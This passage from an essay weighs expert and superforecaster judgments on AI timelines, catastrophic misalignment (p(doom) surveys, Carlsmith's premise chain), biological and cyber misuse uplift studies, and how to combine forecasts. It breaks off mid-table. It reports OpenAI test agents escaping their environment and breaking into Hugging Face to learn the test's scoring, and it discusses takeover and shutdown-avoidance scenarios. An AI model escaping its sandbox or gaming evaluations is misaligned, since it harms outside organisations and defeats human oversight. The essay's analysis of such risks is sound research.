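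adjusted probability = p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

which turns 70% into about 84%. The exponent doesn't have to be 2, and the project chose its own from earlier results.

Without this processing, the outsiders had no clear advantage. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that a plain average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 34.7% therefore probably came from how the answers were combined, which might have helped the analysts too.

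The Good Judgment Project didn't directly compare superforecasters with analysts who had classified information, though its results are often cited as a victory for superforecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a claim that the project beat those analysts by "25 or 30 percent". Two of Good Judgment's own staff, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, explain that the winning method pooled forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary forecasters.

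Goldstein and his colleagues also picked the best method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, notes that the analysts were a small group who had chosen to take part, so they were not a random sample of their profession. They may also have made forecasts outside their specialties, as when a specialist on the Horn of Africa forecasts the rouble. The outsiders received gift cards for taking part and may have tried harder.

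*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found that reading secret intelligence reports did not, on average, make readers more accurate. But the reports used phrases such as "likely", which readers had to translate into numbers. Ranking readers by the accuracy of their translations gave almost the same order as ranking them by the accuracy of their personal forecasts, so the study may partly have measured the readers' own forecasting skill.

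Access to secrets gave these analysts no visible advantage over practised outsiders on questions about world events. This doesn't show that secrets are useless. The secrets may have had little bearing on these questions, or the analysts may have given them too much weight, as some experiments suggest people do with secret information.

The analysts were mostly forecasting what other governments would do. General Groves was doing the same when he used his secret knowledge of uranium supplies to forecast the Soviet bomb. An AI company's employee is in much the same position when she forecasts what regulators, customers or rivals will do, and her forecasts on those subjects deserve the same weight as those of any informed person with a similar record. But when she describes a test she ran on her company's model, she is reporting something she saw, and an outsider without that access should usually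 defer to her.

### From an observation to a probability

An insider's observation can change a forecast much more than her expectation does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a company will release its next model by the end of March. An employee tells him that the model has finished training and passed its main safety tests. He estimates that this would be true by now in 80% of the cases where a March release followed and in 20% of the cases where it didn't. The rule for updating is

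new odds = old odds × (80% ÷ 20%) = (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 4 ≈ 1.7

which is a probability of about 63%.

If she had said only that she expects a release by March, the change would be smaller. Companies' plans often slip, so staff might say this in 90% of the cases where the release happens and 60% of the cases where it doesn't. The multiplier is then 1.5 instead of 4, and the probability rises only to 39%. (All the figures are invented.)

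It is better to ask insiders what they have seen than what they expect. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend the company announced its research intern. His call is weak evidence that either will happen. A forecaster would learn more by asking which results worried him, how often they occurred and whether they appeared in models already public.

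Employees often can't answer such questions because they have promised to keep the results confidential. System cards, in which companies publish test results for a new model, are the next best source, and they usually state what the company measured. Whatever the source, the forecaster should ask how old the observation is. A test result from last week may be news to everyone outside the company, but one from six months ago has probably influenced the public forecasts he is comparing it with.

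## Deciding who is an expert on catastrophic misalignment

Staff at AI companies can report what their newest models have recently done. Some of them also forecast that AI will kill everyone, but they have no more direct experience of that than anyone else. The fear is mostly about misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals their developers or users did not intend. Sufficiently capable misaligned systems might permanently take control away from people, or kill them. This has never happened, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it.

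Waiting won't produce much of a track record either. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and another gives it 0.4%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If people are still around in 2100, that favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.03, because the first gave survival a 97% chance and the second gave it 99.6%.

Several groups have some claim to be experts on catastrophic misalignment. Alignment researchers study how AI systems come to have the wrong goals and how to prevent it. Other machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, and safety engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power know how complicated systems fail. Philosophers can check whether the argument that misalignment could be catastrophic is coherent. Superforecasters may know little about any of this, but they have a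 record of accurate forecasts on a wide range of questions.

### Probabilities by group

Someone's "p(doom)" is the probability they assign to such a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

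The estimates of Christiano, an alignment researcher, show how much the definition of catastrophe matters. In a 2023 post he gave a 22% chance to an AI takeover and 46% to humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Without a number, that phrase is as hard to interpret as Fermi's "remote possibility".

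Other researchers did give numbers that month. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

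Surveys are a better guide to what whole groups think. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median probability of extinction by 2100 from any cause as 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives 3% and 0.38% respectively, but these two figures need checking against the institute's own report.

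AI Impacts asks a broader question, about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk also answered a similar question.

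| Who answered | When | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | 10% | 18.3% |
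| People at the existential-risk meeting | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 2025–26 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 40–60% | 50.5% |

These rows are about different events. Someone who expected AI to take over most important decisions while everyone stayed alive would give a high answer to AI Impacts and a low one to the tournament. So the table doesn't show that AI researchers were three times as worried as the tournament's experts.

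The wording also matters within a single survey. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question about any AI advance. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, so the answers reflect something besides settled beliefs.

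Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. The Forecasting Research Institute has evidence that the question's format affects people's answers. When it asked members of the public to type a percentage for AI-caused extinction, the median was 5%. When the question included examples of very rare events for comparison, the median fell to far less than one in a million. AI researchers differ from the public, but they may also be reluctant to type a percentage as small as 0.001%.

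The median also doesn't show how far apart the respondents are. For the December 2024 survey, Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives 1% for the least worried quarter of researchers and 25% for the most worried quarter. He argues that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here. Researchers who give a high probability may still worry more about other things. Portfolio reports that 46% of the respondents had substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with 83% for AI that makes false information easier to spread.

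Some widely quoted figures aren't about misalignment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But "catastrophic" included a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. More than four in ten researchers in the Cybernews poll gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, but the largest group named malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years.

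### Do the people who study misalignment know it best?

The simplest argument for trusting alignment researchers is that they have thought about the problem for years, while most AI researchers have not. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who work on machine learning, about their familiarity with terms from AI safety research. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, or knew only the name. The survey also asked about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement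 with it.

This only weakly supports the alignment researchers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who find a theory convincing tend to learn its vocabulary whether or not the theory is true, as probably happens with astrology.

Field's sample has problems too. Most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of them answered the scored questions.

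He also tested his explanation more directly in a small experiment. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on opinions. If ignorance caused most of the scepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds, although a five-minute text may be too little to change views held for years.

Forecasts that have already resolved are better evidence for the tournament's experts, who came closer than its superforecasters on AI test results. Longterm Wiki reports, for example, that the superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time one did, in July 2025. These results favour the experts on how capable AI will be, but they are much weaker evidence on whether capable AI will have dangerous goals, which none of the tests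 measured.

The main argument against counting alignment researchers as experts is selection, since few people spend their careers on a danger they think is imaginary. The effect can be large. The Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, gave an average of 50.5% before it started. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from SMARTmania, describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, published by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

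But selection explains only why a sample contains so many worried people. It doesn't show whether they are wrong. Many people who study earthquakes entered the field because they thought earthquakes were dangerous. Selection also affects other groups. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone is less likely to take a job making it more capable, so a survey of AI researchers probably includes too few worried people. Money can also bias people in either direction. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

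A fairer test is to look at worried people's forecasts when someone can check their answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence when they face little risk of embarrassment. The pattern could also arise without bias, because someone who fears only systems that don't exist yet has no reason to expect anything unusual next year.

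The strongest believers also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which is harder to excuse because it suggests that they talked mostly to people who agreed with them. But the superforecasters didn't seem especially open-minded in the tournament either. Both sides discussed the question for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, and neither changed its forecasts much.

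### Base rates for something without precedent

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, which is very low for human extinction. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so the natural risk per century is probably no more than about 0.03%. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI is more than ten times that, so they did not just use the natural rate.

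Critics say an AI more capable than people would be more like a new and cleverer species than another asteroid, and Neanderthals died out soon after modern humans reached Europe. On that comparison, 0.38% is far too low. But the comparison rests on a handful of cases, and people design, test and switch off AI systems, which nobody did with modern humans. The forecast depends mostly on which comparison one chooses, and no group has a record of choosing well for an event like this.

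Another complaint is that general forecasters haven't engaged with the argument. A former employee of a forecasting platform has said that the professional forecasters he questioned about AI risk often knew almost nothing of it. This may be true of many, but it can't explain the tournament, where the experts had months to make their case. Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, also had some of them review a long report by Joseph Carlsmith on this risk. Their median probability of catastrophe by 2070 was about 1%, against his original 5%. (The 1% needs checking against the company's published reviews.)

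A reader of Hanania points out that some low forecasts surely assume that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. A forecaster who assumes this can't consistently use her low number to argue that restrictions are unnecessary. Anyone using such a forecast to decide on rules should ask for two forecasts, one that assumes the rules are adopted and one that assumes they aren't.

### Carlsmith's chain

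Carlsmith, who also estimated the brain's compute, divided the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six statements in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each statement a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Statement | Carlsmith's probability | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, agents that plan well and understand how power works | 65% | AI researchers, and chip specialists about the cost |
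| Companies or governments have strong incentives to deploy them | 80% | Economists, staff who know the companies' plans |
| Agents that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | Alignment researchers, engineers who train models |
| Some deployed agents do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | Safety engineers, security specialists |
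| People fail to correct this, and nearly all of humanity loses power permanently | 40% | Security and political specialists, emergency planners |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Philosophers |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The product is only as reliable as the conditional probabilities used, but the list of premises is useful even to someone who rejects all his numbers, because it shows that no group is expert on the whole question.

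The tournament's superforecasters and experts probably disagree more about the later statements, on which neither group has a record, than about the first. The superforecasters underestimated AI test results, so they may have been too doubtful about the first statement. But even if that statement were certain, Carlsmith's total would rise only from 5% to 8%. For the first statement alone to explain the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, the superforecasters would have had to give it less than about one chance in eight.

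Alignment researchers have the best claim to expertise on the third statement. They can say which training methods have produced unintended goals, how often, and whether the fixes still worked in the next model. A machine-learning researcher who has never worked on alignment can still check their experiments, and her doubts about a method deserve more weight than her general sense of how likely a catastrophe is.

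Safety engineers are the right people to judge the fourth statement because they are used to asking how one fault spreads. In 1975 an American study estimated that a nuclear reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 years and had suffered five, three of them at Fukushima after one tsunami. The study covered only American designs, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how a shared cause can invalidate a calculation that treats failures as independent. The same concern applies to AI because thousands of copies of one model share all its faults.

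Some safety engineers doubt that this risk can be calculated. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they resemble religious arguments. This is a good objection to a single figure for extinction within a decade. It is weaker against the fourth statement, which specifies a measurable amount of damage.

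No one is an obvious expert on the fifth statement, which depends on whether people would notice in time, whether they could switch the systems off, and what the systems could do in the physical world. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, told Scripps News that an AI might make dangerous organisms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks this would more likely fail, because every step of assembling a virus has to happen in the right order and conditions. On that point, Xing's opinion should count for more than an alignment researcher's.

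### What the July break-in can settle

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and then moved to contain them. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them.

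This is evidence for Carlsmith's first statement. The agents worked together on a long task against a real organisation, which many people a few years earlier would have doubted they could do. This doesn't show that they could pursue a plan for months or understand how to gain power over people.

The evidence on incentives is mixed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the break-in, so the incident did not remove the commercial reasons to deploy capable agents. But OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a company can evidently hold back a release, at least for a while.

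On the third statement, the break-in shows that current training can produce agents that pursue something their developers didn't ask for, by means their developers didn't allow. That is hard to reconcile with the view, held by 37% of Field's respondents, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. But one failure doesn't show that the problem is hard to fix. To judge that, we would need to know whether agents keep doing such things after developers have seriously tried to train the behaviour out of them.

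The damage was nowhere near $1 trillion, so the incident is almost no evidence about whether failures become enormous. People stopped the agents, which is encouraging about correction, but OpenAI took a week to work out whose they were, which is less encouraging. These agents were trying to get information about a test. Stopping agents that were trying to keep running, and had planned for someone trying to stop them, could be much harder, and nobody has had to do it. The break-in has no bearing on the sixth statement, which is about values.

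### Questions that resolve sooner

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to look for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the most useful was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would remove one reason to doubt that catastrophe was likely, though it would not prove that it was.

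A client can do something similar by putting the same questions to an alignment researcher, a safety engineer and a superforecaster, such as whether an AI agent acting without instructions will cause more than $1 billion in damage by the end of 2028, or whether a developer will find that one of its agents had been running outside its control for more than a month. Each person should write down a probability before the next incident, because afterwards nearly everyone will say they expected it.

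The answers should affect only the matching parts of the chain. An alignment researcher who correctly forecasts which models will exceed their permissions deserves more trust about the third statement, but has not shown skill at forecasting how governments would react. If the client has to decide before any of these questions resolve, it would be sensible to plan for a range from the superforecasters' figure to the alignment researchers', and to check which decisions would be the same at 0.4% and at 10%.

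## Asking security specialists and AI specialists about misuse

Misuse occurs when a person who wants to do harm uses AI to do it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was not misuse in this sense, because the agents that carried it out had no human attacker behind them. Much of what determines whether misuse happens lies outside AI research.

Suppose a man who has never hacked anything wants to steal a hospital's patient records. Whether AI leads to a theft depends on five components:

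1. What the model can do, such as finding a weakness in the hospital's software.
2. What he gains from the model. This is uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's ability to do a task, compared with other tools such as a search engine.
3. What else stands in his way, such as selling the records without getting caught.
4. How many people like him would try.
5. How defenders respond, from the AI company that closes his account to the hospital that repairs the weakness first.

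AI specialists know the most about what the model can do, and security specialists know the most about the obstacles, the attackers and the defences. Neither field alone covers uplift, which is how much the AI helps an attacker. The most reliable way to measure uplift is to give the AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare their results.

### A test result that came years early

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%.

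Participants also made conditional forecasts. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% on the assumption that, by early 2026, an AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why an experiment has gone wrong. Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, only months after they answered. The generalists had not expected this either.

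Experts were more hopeful about defences. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, and if the leading AI models were closed and resistant to jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Some companies still publish their models for anyone to download and alter, so the 0.4% forecast depends on rules that are not in force.

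### 153 beginners in a laboratory

A model's high score on a troubleshooting test doesn't show that a beginner using it could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners directly. In summer 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone over eight weeks on tasks that together model the work of producing a virus.

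Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The raw comparison is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

The team fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with a modest uplift, no uplift or a slight reduction in success, but a fivefold uplift from those AI models looks very unlikely. For the three core tasks combined, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that interval implies a rate of about 5% to 16% with AI.

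The trial was too small for successes this rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

The AI group showed signs of a benefit at the intermediate steps, where it was ahead on 21 of the 22 that the team tracked. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner.

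### Why test scores and laboratory success came apart

One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), recalls that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. That result came from testing the model alone, but the beginners in the trial had to know what to ask it and how to recognise a bad answer.

Novices using a model don't get the full benefit of its ability, even when the whole task is on a screen. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts scored 22% on the virology test, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models working without a person scored 55–61%. The novices may have had older models, which would explain part of the gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) still concludes that AI can bring people with limited training to expert level or above on computer-based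 work.

Participants in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

The participants' conversations with the models suggest that the main obstacle was something other than a lack of hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined one task in which people had to make some choices on the computer before starting any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 41% of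 those 29 succeeded.

The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway, so hands-on success could have been lower than 41%. The reanalysis, by RAND and SecureBio (the non-profit that developed the virology test), weakens the case for relying on beginners' clumsiness to prevent misuse, because developers can improve a model's advice much faster than people can learn lab skills.

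According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Its internal lab studies of novices also found more uplift than Hong's trial did. Writing a plan is only one step, so the fivefold figure shouldn't go into a forecast as the uplift for the whole task.

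### Who forecast the trial best

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for the share of beginners who would finish the core tasks. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the uplift each group implied:

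| | Internet only | With AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists knew the work best but overestimated the beginners the most. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

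Virologists may find it hard to imagine not knowing things they learned twenty years ago. Yet the group's estimates implied an uplift of 1.3, very close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the same tasks. Ratios of medians are a crude measure, but they suggest that the virologists' main mistake was in estimating how often beginners succeed without AI. A larger pilot study could have supplied that base rate.

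After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Even the 0.3% is odd, because by then AI had already matched the top virologists on the test, which the experts in the 2025 study had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants, and some people in the later one may not have heard about o3's score. Another likely reason is that the condition meant something different while it was hypothetical. An expert who expected the result after 2030 would have had to picture an extremely capable AI arriving early. The 2025 model that passed the test still misled beginners, so passing was weaker evidence of danger than it had seemed. When a condition comes true, it is worth asking experts for a new forecast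 instead of using the old conditional one.

### Beyond the laboratory

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a weapon requires many steps to succeed in sequence. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is less than 1%. If AI made one step certain, the overall chance would only double, to 1.6%.

But by the same arithmetic, if AI raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise about tenfold, to 8%. People can also repeat a step that fails, as Hong's participants could. So the argument depends on how many steps AI improves, and specialists disagree about that. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, who write from long laboratory experience, think the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills and that security planners rely too much on people's inexperience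 (*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, 2026).

How many people would attempt an attack is a question for specialists in terrorism. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," the researcher David Manheim told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and those who do seldom have the skills. Dario Amodei worries that AI will supply the skills. If he is right, the number of people with the motive matters much more than it did, but attacks have been too rare to give a good base rate.

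The forecasting record is also thin. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions one exercise, published in 2014, in which futurists and biosecurity experts forecast biological attacks by various groups over the next decade. The paper takes the limited evidence to favour superforecasters. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament generally gave lower figures than biorisk experts. For catastrophes from natural pathogens, however, the two groups' medians were 1% and 0.85%. They therefore seem to disagree much more about what people will do with biology than about disease.

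*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines several components in a simple model. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A client can ask an epidemiologist about the deaths per epidemic without consulting an AI specialist.

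### Cyberattacks, where the tests come faster

Cybersecurity specialists get evidence sooner. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures time horizons as METR does, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

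A rough calculation shows how much the revisions matter. AISI gives 16 minutes as the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Getting from there to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings:

at 8 months each: 39 months, or the end of 2028  
at 4.7 months each: 23 months, or August 2027

By May 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take people eight hours or more. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, so the starting point could be too low. Still, someone who had extended either trend would probably have been at least a year late. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

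AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of them, two years after the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. A newer version of the model soon completed that attack in six of ten attempts, and an attack on a second network in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results are better evidence of what a model can do than of what would happen to a well-run bank.

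Security practitioners have published few forecasts specific enough to compare with these results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came close in May 2025, when it judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. (The wording needs checking against the centre's assessment.) British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean roughly 25% to 35%, which makes the word easier to interpret than Fermi's "remote". The simulated attack came 11 months later, and the real break-in at Hugging Face came three months after that. Whether either was "advanced" is debatable. A forecast of 30% would score 0.49 if a judge counted the break-in and 0.09 if not.

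Feedback is quicker in cybersecurity partly because a tester can run the same attack on a simulated network ten times in a day at little expense. AISI revised its trend within three months. Hong's trial took eight weeks of laboratory time, its results appeared six months after it ended, and the analysis of what had gone wrong appeared nine months after the results. By then the models in the trial were out of date. Real cyberattacks are also common, so defenders learn from them constantly, whereas biological attacks are rare.

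But this faster feedback is mostly about capability. Criminals don't publish how much AI helped them, and victims often keep quiet too. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how models would perform against defended systems. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, so better hacking scores don't directly lead to more successful attacks. A practitioner who knows how long companies take to install fixes can help more with that part of the forecast than someone who follows the scores.

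### Do the two groups make opposite mistakes?

People sometimes say that security specialists underestimate AI models and that AI specialists overlook practical obstacles. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Biosecurity experts expected the virology result at least five years later than it came, and the cyber trend needed a large revision within months. But superforecasters also expected the virology result too late, and AI researchers have underestimated scores in their own field, so security specialists aren't the only ones who underestimate the models.

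The claim about AI specialists has less evidence behind it, though there are examples. When the virology test came out, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told TIME (*AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*) that models were gaining "a concerning amount of practical knowledge". AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that models might turn amateurs into capable attackers. The trial a few months later found at most a modest effect on beginners.

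Other AI researchers had already raised the practical obstacles. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) stressed that biological knowledge is only one part of the chain, and cited a RAND experiment with 45 people in which groups using AI didn't produce significantly better attack plans than groups using only the internet. No one asked AI specialists as a group to forecast Hong's trial, so there is no score to compare with the virologists'. The specialists who did take part overestimated the beginners too. Hong and colleagues found that growing cells was not as hard as people had expected, while the later tasks were harder than their expert advisers had suggested.

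So hiring a biologist doesn't guarantee that a forecast will allow for the right obstacles. Someone who teaches beginners in a laboratory might judge those obstacles better than a leading virologist, though nobody seems to have tested this. Before asking a biosecurity specialist about risk, a client should give her the newest models' test results and the 6.6% success rate of beginners without AI. An AI specialist who cites a high score should say whether a person was using the model, how much that person already knew, and what the same person managed without it. Nobody appears to have published this information for beginners using 2026 models in a laboratory. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a 7% success rate if someone repeated the trial in 2026, but they made that forecast before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from bad advice.

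## Combining specialists' answers into one forecast

Suppose a client wants to know whether AI will handle half of customer-support calls by the end of 2029. She has consulted a speech researcher, a pricing analyst, a call-centre consultant and a lawyer, so she has four probabilities and still needs one forecast. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The researcher gives a 90% chance that the systems will be good enough, and the analyst gives a 90% chance that they will be affordable. The consultant puts 40% on firms handing over half their calls, and the lawyer puts 85% on the law allowing it. Multiplying gives

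0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.275

Now suppose each specialist was averaging over two equally likely worlds. In the fast world AI improves quickly until 2029, and in the slow world it doesn't.

| Component | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
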